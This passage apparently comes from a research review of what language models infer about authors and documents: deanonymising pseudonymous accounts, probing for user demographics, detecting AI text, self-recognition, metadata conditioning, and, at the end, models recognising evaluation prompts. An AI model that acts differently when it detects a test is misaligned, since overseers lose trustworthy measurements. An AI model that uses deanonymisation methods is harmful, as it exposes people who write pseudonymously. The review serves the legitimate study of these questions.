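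They used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right, it found 45% of the accounts. Without the detailed comparison in step 3, it found 4%, and an older method that used fixed lists of attributes found 0.1%. In another test, they split each Reddit user's comments into two sets at least a year apart and tried to match the sets among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third at the same threshold.

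These figures probably overstate the risk to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to their LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

The method relies mainly on what people say about themselves, which research on writing style usually tries to exclude. It also needs much more text than the single comments and reviews that Desai and colleagues used. In their experiment, the possible authors and their habits had to be in the model's weights already. In a search, the candidates and the evidence about them come from outside, and the model only has to collect and compare clues. Success at searching is therefore little evidence that a model forms a belief about an author's identity while reading, though it does show that ordinary posts contain enough information to support one.

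### Age, sex, education and income

Most authors are not well known enough for a model to name, but a model can still infer personal details about them. According to Lermen and colleagues' summary, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer an author's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy.

In a smaller test in 2024, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of many 2012 dating profiles and asked it to answer questions about the writer in one word. They recorded the probability of each possible answer. The model was right about the writer's sex 86% of the time. It also did better on education and ethnicity than a guess based on the overall proportions, but not on sexual orientation or whether the writer was over 30. Dating profiles tend to describe their authors, however, and the model's accuracy on sex fell to 80% on student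 essays about set topics.

A newer model, GPT-4, did no better on the same test. One possible reason is that developers train assistants not to stereotype people by such traits, which could change a model's answers without removing its inferences.

Later systems combine several steps. Du and colleagues' AutoProfiler (2025) uses four cooperating AI agents to extract personal details from a pseudonymous account, with a reported accuracy of 85 to 92%. This isn't comparable to the 86% for GPT-3.5, because the agents read much more than 300 words and looked for different details. Lermen and colleagues' method starts with similar inferences, but they measured whether the method identified the right person, not whether each inference was correct.

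### Obscure authors, invented reasons and untested predictions

Models mostly fail to recognize people with little public writing. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it did not know. Claude also failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little, but its wrong guesses were sometimes close. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members, both friends of hers. It may have picked up habits of phrasing that the group shared. That would fit the idea that a model describes an unknown writer in terms of similar known ones, but a handful of examples can't establish it.

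The reasons models give for their answers are harder to trust than the answers. Claude told Piper that one clue that she had written a film review was that effective altruists famously love the film. Piper is associated with effective altruism, a charity movement, but she doubts that its members love the film. Desai and colleagues found that web searches supported 96% of the checkable factual claims in a sample of explanations, but a true statement about an author may still have played no part in the guess.

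When Opus 5.5 judged that a person had written a text, it sometimes argued that a date in the text showed it was older than language models. To test whether dates affected these verdicts, the researchers took 190 documents that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on either the words or the ideas changed, about as many as when they ran the same prompt again, so dates rarely decided its answers.

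The most important gap for the theory is between naming an author and predicting what that author would write next. A model asked who wrote a text has to predict a name, and it might work out the author only when asked. Desai and colleagues' closest evidence on this gap comes from imitation. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, had it write two comments in the style of each account, and then asked it who had written them.

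| Accounts | Number | Opus 5.5 named the imitated account at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar, but identified | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar and not identified | 149 | 0% |

Of the 88 accounts the model imitated successfully, it had identified 79 from real comments, so identifying and imitating an author probably draw on some of the same knowledge. But it failed to imitate more than half of the accounts it could identify. The model also judged its own imitations, and might have recognised its own version of a person more easily than a human reader would.

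The imitation test also started with an author's name. A base model continuing an unsigned essay would have to infer the author from the text and use that inference without being asked. To test this, researchers could have a model continue unsigned texts by authors it can name, and check whether it predicts each author's real next paragraph better than it could from the topic and genre alone. Desai and colleagues did not run such a test. If a model encodes authorship information but answers questions about it incorrectly, researchers would need a probe to find that information.

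## What probes show about author identity and demographics inside a model

A model encodes a property of an author, such as age, if a probe can decode it from the activations. It uses the property if changing that part of the activations changes the text it generates accordingly. It reports the property if it gives the right answer when asked. Desai and colleagues asked models to name authors, so they tested only what models report.

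### Probes for a chatbot user's traits

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows the model's apparent inferences about the user and lets the user change them. The user is both the author of the messages the model interprets and the audience for its reply.

Chen, Wu and colleagues probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, a post-trained chatbot. To get labelled examples, they had language models play users of a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They trained two kinds of linear probe for each attribute. "Reading" probes, which use the activations after an added prompt that asks the model about the user, were right 94 to 98% of the time. "Control" probes, which use the activations at the end of the user's own message, were right 91 to 96% of the time.

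The researchers steered the model along the control probes' directions while it answered 30 questions per attribute. GPT-4 judged that the steering changed the answers to suit the intended kind of user 93 to 100% of the time. For example, when a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, steering towards low socioeconomic status made the model answer that there were no direct flights.

### What the wording gives away by itself

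In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well a much simpler method would do. Let T be the property, I the full input to the model, and O some restricted description of that input. Garg defines a floor and a ceiling:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation left in T once O is known, so the floor is the share of the variation that the best possible predictor could explain from the restricted description. The ceiling is the same quantity for the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the fraction of the headroom that it recovers:

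U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 gives a U of 0.25 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, but a U of 0.83 if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling 0.7.

Garg applied this method to the conversations that Chen, Wu and colleagues released. The restricted description was a set of counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. A simple classifier learned to predict each attribute from these counts, without a language model. Garg used accuracy in place of explained variation, and set the ceiling to 1 because nobody knows the true ceiling.

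| | Chance | Floor (wording alone) | Reading probe | Control probe | U, reading | U, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. Garg relies on the raw comparison because the normalised scores look erratic. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so a difference of 0.02 can change U by a quarter or more. The floor was almost the same, 0.91 to 0.98, when only the user's side of each conversation was used, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote, not in the chatbot's replies.

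The probe's 98% accuracy at predicting a user's age is not evidence for or against the model having inferred that age, because a network that only kept track of which words occurred would support an equally accurate probe. The role-played users were written to reveal their attributes, so the probes had almost no room to do better than a classifier based on word counts.

Chen, Wu and colleagues noted that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers. This would happen whether or not the network gradually works the attributes out, because the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, and information from earlier words takes several layers to collect there. The probes also worked on 19 real users, with 78% accuracy after six turns of conversation. Testing on real users avoids the role-play, but real users also reveal themselves in their choice of words, and Garg's floor does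 not cover them.

A fair test needs clues whose meaning a model could know from pretraining but a classifier could not learn from the probe's own training examples. These clues must still be in the wording, because any reader has to infer the author from it. For instance, researchers could train an age probe on conversations about school and pensions, then test it on conversations that reveal age only through the songs people remember. Garg found that probes for truth pass a test of this kind. After training on statements that compare numbers, they judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier based on wording did no better than chance. Garg ran no such test on user attributes, though the accuracy of word-count classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's role-play did fall to between 76 and 90% on Llama-2-Chat's, evidently because they had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of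 playing a user.

A word counter outside the model could match the probe's accuracy, so the steering results are better evidence of a user model. Adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's answers in ways that fit the attribute, which means later layers respond to that direction. This still doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Steering can push activations further than any real conversation would, and a push towards low status might work simply by making cheap options more likely to come up. Researchers could test whether the model normally relies on the direction by removing it from the activations in ordinary conversations and checking whether the answers to rich and poor users become more alike.

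### Human or AI: what models encode and what they answer

Whether a human or an AI wrote a text is a useful test case for comparing what models encode with what they report, because the right answer is known for every text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

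Each model read a text and then the question of whether a human had written it or an AI had generated it. Laubrock recorded the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", and summarised these scores as

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and z converts that chance into standard deviations of a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the scores don't distinguish the two kinds of text, a d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher 76% of the time, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to score higher. The table compares answers to the same plain prompt before and after post-training.

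| d′ | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers, base models (range) | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers, post-trained models (range) | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and almost perfect scores on the other texts. By Garg's standard, these probes don't show that the models compute anything beyond the wording. But Laubrock's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the information is available to the model, even though the models mostly failed to use it in their answers.

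In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts and only the strength of its preference varied, so a negative d′ does not mean that most of the answers were wrong. A bias towards answering "human" would shift the scores of all texts equally, so it can't explain the reversed order. The models must have been treating some marks of human writing as marks of AI. On the chats, most of the post-trained models took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, which might fit a stereotype of formal machine prose, but the AI-written chat messages relied more on verbs than the students' did.

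Marks of AI authorship also vary with the type of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, it tended to score human text as more AI-like than AI text in the Gemma and Qwen models, with a median d′ of about −0.5. So even a model that used the same criterion for AI writing throughout could distinguish AI from human text well in news but do worse than chance in chats.

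Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons on the same prompt. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), and it was −0.29 across three differently worded prompts. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons that Laubrock made.

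The experiment also tested directly whether the models use a prior. Some prompts stated that about 20% of the texts were by AI, and others stated 80%. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log odds of AI authorship by log 16, or four bits, for every text. The base models shifted by only 6 to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log odds in general. One model's shift nearly halved when the sentence stating the shares gave the human share first. The models clearly took the base rate into account, but none consistently gave it the correct weight.

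### Where post-training changes the answer

Laubrock swapped parts between versions of the same model to find where the loss arises. The main tests used OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the loss appeared in both models at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

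One method joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version had −0.04. Replacing the first 8 of the fine-tuned version's 32 layers with those from the base model raised d′ to 0.59, so restoring the early layers was enough to reverse the drop. OLMo 2 required replacing the first 16 layers.

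The other method exchanges activations between the base and fine-tuned models at chosen places in the prompt. A transformer produces its answer at the last position, and later positions can draw on earlier ones but not the reverse. Information about a text must therefore reach the last position either directly or through the question that follows the text. At layer 16, exchanging the text's activations changed almost nothing. Exchanging those at the question and the answer cue after it transferred the difference between the models. The Apertus base model fell to −0.42, and the fine-tuned version rose to 0.41. OLMo 2 behaved similarly. By the middle of the network, post-training had therefore changed how information passes from the text to the question much more than how the network represents the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, but not of OLMo 2, exchanging the text's activations also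 transferred part of the difference.

Post-training can also help a model's answers reflect information that a probe finds inside it. In the Apertus base model, a probe perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", but the model's own answers were worse than chance (d′ = −0.88). After fine-tuning, the answers were perfect too. The fine-tuning examples may explain the difference. OLMo 2's included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none asking whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

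To test this idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of German news texts. The added judgements raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries. They lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats, as expected if the model had learned signs of AI-written news that don't carry over to chats. A small amount of training can therefore determine which way a model interprets information it already encodes. The experiment did not reproduce the loss from the official fine-tuning, so the cause of that loss is still unknown.

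### Recognising one's own writing

In Laubrock's pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages, respectively, as AI-written. Some models do better on longer or less disguised texts. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed that small post-trained model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. Across four sets of texts, the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's between 52 and 66% of the time, which was clearly above chance on three of the sets. The base model scored between 48 and 50%.

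When paired texts were trimmed to equal length, the post-trained model could still distinguish its own text from a human's but could hardly distinguish it from another post-trained model's, perhaps because it was recognising the style that such models share. Before trimming, its own texts were usually longer, and it correctly used greater length as a sign of its own work. The base model also responded to length on some of the texts, but it treated the longer text as someone else's, so both versions evidently encoded length.

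Ackerman and Panickssery also computed a direction from the difference in average activations between the model's own texts and human ones. Cheerful, conversational texts scored high on this direction, and unpleasant or highly technical ones scored low, which again suggests that it detects assistant-like prose. The base model's own texts also scored higher than texts by others. The score correlated with the model's answers only in the post-trained model, and only weakly, at about 0.11 to 0.14.

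Interventions had much larger effects. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Adding the direction had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it did not just make the model more likely to agree. Removing the direction where the model forms its answer reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model ordinarily relies on it to make the claim. Removing it from the text being judged made the model less confident in the right answer in only 53 to 58% of trials, so the direction seems to matter more for the decision than for recognising the style.

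*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether the writing a model judges to be its own changes with its persona. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries as each persona in turn and as the default Assistant, the character that post-training gives it. As the Assistant, it put a probability of 0.89 on having written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 on the pirate's. Each persona's summaries received their highest probability when the model judged them as that same persona, with an average of 0.78. The judgements were not symmetrical. As the pirate, the model put a probability of 0.97 on having written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it put only 0.30 on the pirate's.

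Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, predicted many of these judgements. Let Hₑ(x) be the average entropy when the model reads text x as persona e. For personas with a distinctive voice, the best predictor was

H_Assistant(x) − Hₑ(x)

When the model played a pirate, it was more likely to claim it had written a text if it was less uncertain about the text as the pirate than as the Assistant. Comparing the pirate with the persona that had actually written the text predicted these claims much less well. G. also tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant as the reference for this comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas judging authorship, the Assistant was among the three best references.

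G. speculates that the model compares two hypotheses about the source, "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", which would resemble the log-odds formula. But the formula depends on the probability of the actual words, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was before each word. Entropy is also only part of the explanation, because the model correctly denies having written famous passages even though its entropy on them is very low. On judges left out of the fit, predictions based on entropy correlated at 0.47 with the model's judgements.

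A model may respond differently to its own writing even when nobody asks who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models have lower entropy on text they wrote themselves than on text by other models, even when all the models had the same persona. Entropy was lowest on text a model had written as the default Assistant. This is a difference in the model's predictions, so it is closer to the theory's central claim than an answer to a question about authorship. However, the experiment concerns only one unusual source, the model itself, and who wrote a human text may not have a similar effect.

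### Where in the network authorship signals appear

Signals of authorship appear in a model's early layers. In Ackerman and Panickssery's 32-layer model, the texts' tokens matched the self-recognition direction best at layers 4 to 6, even in the base model and without a question about authorship. The link between this direction and the model's answer emerged only at layers 14 to 16 of the post-trained version. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate a model's own short news summaries from human ones about equally well at every layer after the first. A difference that a classifier can detect so early may mostly reflect word choice, which Garg's floor would measure.

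In the 80-layer model that G. studied, the first 20 to 30 layers seemed to matter most for self-recognition. G. also found signs that the model recognises famous human authors in a similar way, with the answer emerging at the same layers and positions. Changing the activations of a summary alone did not effectively make the model claim to have written it. Steering along a direction related to entropy could raise or lower the model's claims of authorship across almost the whole range, provided that the steering included the words before the summary. When G. steered only the words of the summary, claims fell in both steering directions.

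The layer where a network uses an author's style can depend on how its output is read. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared models that judge whether two academic passages have the same authors. The models started from the same pretrained network, learned from the same data and differed only in how they compared passages. One averaged the activations of each passage's tokens and compared the averages, while another compared the passages token by token. Recall among the top 20 results was 49% for the token-by-token model and 12% for the averaging model.

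Probes decoded average word length, punctuation and the frequency of words such as "the" equally well from both models, and also from a network that had never trained on authorship. Kulumba and colleagues then gave each model a passage by the wrong authors and replaced one layer's activations with those for the right passage. This restored the correct ranking in more than three quarters of cases from layer 10 onwards in the averaging model, but only from layer 16 in the token-by-token model. Yet probes could read the same features of style in both models from the earliest layers.

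## How models recognise the type and origin of a document

Researchers can study how a language model infers a document's type and origin through metadata conditioning, which means putting a label of origin, such as a web address, at the start of each training document. They compare the resulting model with one trained on the same documents without labels. Because the label makes it unnecessary to infer the origin, any difference between the models reveals something about what the unlabelled model had to work out.

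Probability theory limits how much a label can improve prediction. If c is the label and x₁, …, xₙ the document, an ideal predictor that knows the label saves, on average,

Σₜ I(c; xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = I(c; x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H(c)

Each term on the left is the information the label gives about one token, given the earlier tokens. H(c) is the label's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify it. With 32 equally common sources, the label saves at most 5 bits over the whole document, or 0.005 bits per token over a thousand tokens. Most of the saving usually comes early, before the source is clear from the text. A label can therefore change the opening of a document a great deal while hardly affecting the average loss.

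### CTRL

The method goes back to *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of labelled text. The first token of every training sequence named its origin, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 forums on Reddit. When prompted with "A knife", the model wrote a scene of someone screaming if the label was for horror stories, and a four-star review saying the knife does the job well if the label was for reviews.

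General web pages carried their full address, which often includes a date. Keskar and colleagues made up addresses for a CNN report about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair when the address contained 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron when it contained 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May when it contained 2018. The model followed the date only roughly, since the 2007 address was for September and Blair had left office in June.

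A labelled model can also be used to infer the likely source of a text. Keskar and colleagues computed the probability of a text under each label and applied Bayes' rule. They gave every label the same prior because the true shares of the training data favoured the largest collections too heavily. The top source for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." was a legal advice forum, and for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet it was Project Gutenberg, a library of old books. For "Global warming is a lie." it was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. A sentence without a full stop may continue, so it is slightly different evidence. The change also suggests that such a short text barely separates the leading candidates.

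The researchers apply Bayes' rule themselves in this calculation, running the network once per label, so the calculation doesn't show that a network does anything similar when it reads an unlabelled text.

### Training with web addresses

Most web text comes with an address, so labelling it by source takes almost no extra work. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) describe a method called MeCo, which puts the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They computed the training loss only on the document, so the model never had to predict the site's name.

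A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering and reasoning tests, with no web address in the prompt. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo reached that score with 33% less data. Gao and colleagues also found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on two other collections of web text. They trained each model only once because of the cost, but they argue that results would vary little between runs.

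The last phase of training, which left out the addresses, was essential. A model given addresses throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them, well below the ordinary model, evidently because it had come to depend on being given the source.

Gao and colleagues then put different web addresses before the test questions, this time with no solved examples in the prompt. They compared the address of the trivia site Fact Monster with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

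| Address in the prompt (% correct) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the trivia site's address raised the score by 6.2 points and 4chan's lowered it by 1.1. The drop is only 11 questions in a thousand and could be chance, but 4chan's address lowered the score on all four tests, while the trivia site's raised it on all four. Since the questions and the model's knowledge were the same each time, the address seems to have changed how accurate a writer the model was imitating.

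Invented web addresses also helped. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. With five solved examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. The gains may have been small because the solved examples already show much about the kind of document.

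Addresses also affected the ordinary model. When Gao and colleagues had both models write freely after Wikipedia's address, both produced less toxic text than without it, though the effect was larger for MeCo. Addresses appear in ordinary web pages, so any model has some chance to learn what tends to follow them. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Weller and colleagues, which improved models' performance by adding phrases like "according to Wikipedia" to the prompt.

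### Random labels

To test whether the wording of the addresses matters, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, so that every Wikipedia article, for example, began with the same meaningless characters. The average score was still 56.7%. It was 56.6% with short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", and 56.2% with only the ending of the address, such as "org".

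So the higher test scores come from learning which documents belong together. The model can learn what each group is like from its documents, so the label only has to mark the group. In the mixture formula, a source can be any grouping that helps prediction, even one without a name. But the wording of the invented addresses must matter, because a model that had seen only random strings as labels could not predict what a site called factquizmaster would contain.

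Researchers don't yet know why grouping raises test scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may organise what it learns better. The model trained with grouping was no better than the ordinary model at predicting unlabelled text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

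### Whether labels weaken inference

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the same question with artificial text, for which they knew every possible source. Each string starts as a single symbol, and each of five steps replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. At each step, one of two sets of replacement rules applies to the whole string. The five choices give 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars, and five labels record the choices.

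The researchers trained otherwise identical 12-layer transformers with none, one, three or all five of the labels. The labels appeared before half of the training strings, and blank tokens replaced them before the other half. In the main tests, blanks replaced the labels for every model. Each model received the first few tokens of a string, completed it, and scored a point if the rules could have produced the result.

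| Labels seen in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given a five-token prompt, the model trained with all the labels never produced a valid string, while the model trained without labels did so 81% of the time. With 25 tokens, the two performed about equally well. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labels help when the prompt is long enough to reveal the source and hurt when it is too short. The table shows the benefit on longer prompts only for models trained with some of the labels. The model trained with all five never clearly outperformed the unlabelled model.

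Their explanation uses the mixture formula, with the labels j in place of the source. The factor p(j | x) corresponds to inferring the grammar from the prompt, and p(y | x, j) to continuing the string under that grammar. When a model is trained without labels, every string trains both factors. Strings with visible labels train only the second, because reading the grammar off the labels is easier than inferring it, and inferring it as well would not lower the loss further. The labelled model therefore gets half as much training at inference, and the grammar is often already given when it learns to continue a string.

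Probe results support this explanation. After only five tokens, probes could identify the grammar better than chance in the model that had seen no labels, but not in the models that had seen three or five. Most of this difference had disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens.

The score of 0.00 is harder to explain. On unlabelled strings, the four models had almost exactly the same prediction loss at every position the researchers checked, including position 5. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that worse inference and better continuation cancel out, but such precise cancellation at every position would be a strange coincidence. Uncertainty about the grammar also should not lead to invalid strings. An ideal predictor that couldn't distinguish two grammars would pick a token that one of them allows, update the probability of each grammar and continue consistently. Even the model trained without labels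 failed on every one-token prompt, so something besides weak inference probably contributes to these failures. The probes are better evidence than this score that labels weaken inference.

### Which labels help, and where to put them

Two later studies used the same 1.5-billion-parameter design and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), compared the effects of labelling documents with their full web address, a rounded score for educational quality, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. The researchers mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training. Only the addresses helped. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model, and it matched the ordinary model's final score after only 60 billion tokens. Without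 solved examples, the two models scored 46.9% and 46.7% respectively. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' finding that longer prompts bring out the benefit.

Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's result. Their version, with the site names removed for the last tenth of training, did no better than the ordinary model. They suggest that differences in the data, models and testing software may explain this. The gains in all these studies are about one percentage point, so such differences could easily hide them.

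Topic and format labels did not speed up training, but they were useful for controlling what the model wrote. Fan and colleagues strengthened a label's influence by choosing the next token x, after text t, in proportion to

p(x | t) · [p(x | t, c) / p(x | t)]^γ

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals p(c | t, x) / p(c | t), the factor by which the token makes the label more probable. With γ = 1, the model writes as it normally would after the label. A larger γ counts the same evidence more than once, so it favours tokens unusually typical of the source. When the model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" as a fashion blog, the text gave his taste in makeup as the reason at γ = 2 and his jewellery at γ = 4.

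In the second study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality and topic labels can speed up training if they are detailed enough. Quality scores in tenths of a point saved about as much training as web addresses did, and open-ended topic descriptions saved about half as much. The researchers also tested the parts of the address separately. The site name alone raised the average score to 47.2%, the rest of the address alone to 46.9%, and the full address to 47.7%.

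Full addresses were also the only labels that lowered the prediction loss during training. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, since the end of an address often contains words from the page's title that the model can reuse. A full address has far more entropy than a site name, so it can save far more bits, but much of that saving does not come from recognising the source.

A label at the end of a document cannot help the model predict the text, which it has already read. Fan and colleagues included the label in the training penalty so that the model would practise inferring it. With detailed topic descriptions at the end, the model needed 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score, a smaller saving than with the best labels at the start. Rounded quality scores helped at the end but not at the start. More precise scores did little at the end, perhaps because training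 focused too much on predicting them exactly.

### What models encode without labels

In the same study, Fan and colleagues trained probes on activations from no later than the 100th token to predict a document's topic, its quality and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written it. At the intermediate layer they compared, the model trained without labels gave the lowest accuracy on all three. This is consistent with Higuchi and colleagues' results, because their labelled models had caught up well before the 100th token. As with probes for authors' traits, a simple classifier based on word counts might do well on these tasks.

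In another experiment, Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens before most training documents, and the average score still rose slightly, to 47.1%. The model's attention pattern over these tokens varied with the quality of the document, but showed no clear difference between topics or formats. The model had apparently learned to distinguish levels of quality without quality labels.

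The best evidence that models recognise genre is still the story experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, in which probes on an ordinary chatbot's activations closely predicted the chatbot's ratings of a story's genre. The evidence for register, meaning how formal or technical the language is, is less direct. Ackerman and Panickssery were not looking for register, but the direction they found for a model's own writing also separated conversational text from technical prose.

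Date is harder to study because a text's vocabulary and subject matter both change over time. CTRL's news reports show that a model can use a date it is given, but inferring an unstated date is a different ability. Researchers could test for it by training a probe to predict the year of undated political news, then applying the probe to undated sports reports. They could then change the part of the activations the probe uses and see whether the model mentions different people and prices.

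### Recognising a test

Some prompts come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers use to measure a model's abilities and safety. If a model recognises such a prompt and behaves differently because of it, the results may not apply to ordinary use. A model can recognise a test question without believing that it is being tested, since a student might paste an exam question into a chatbot to get help. The scoring rules in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) treat recognising a test question and believing that one is being tested as separate inferences.

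In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families beat the older ones.

Whether a model classed a transcript as a test depended on the question it was asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the origin of transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, it classed more than 89% of them as tests, but at most 5% when asked about the motive behind them. The models' judgements also depended on which model had written the assistant's replies. All six models in one comparison judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so a judgement about a document's type can partly be a judgement about its author.

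Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters encode the difference between real use and evaluation without being asked about it. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. The resulting direction separated real chatbot requests from questions in an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. In the two Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the direction worked to some extent even before post-training. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened it, and later stages changed it little.

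At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. Heidari and colleagues made three of four models mention tests more often by steering them towards the evaluator side. However, the steering direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it might simply make such words more likely.

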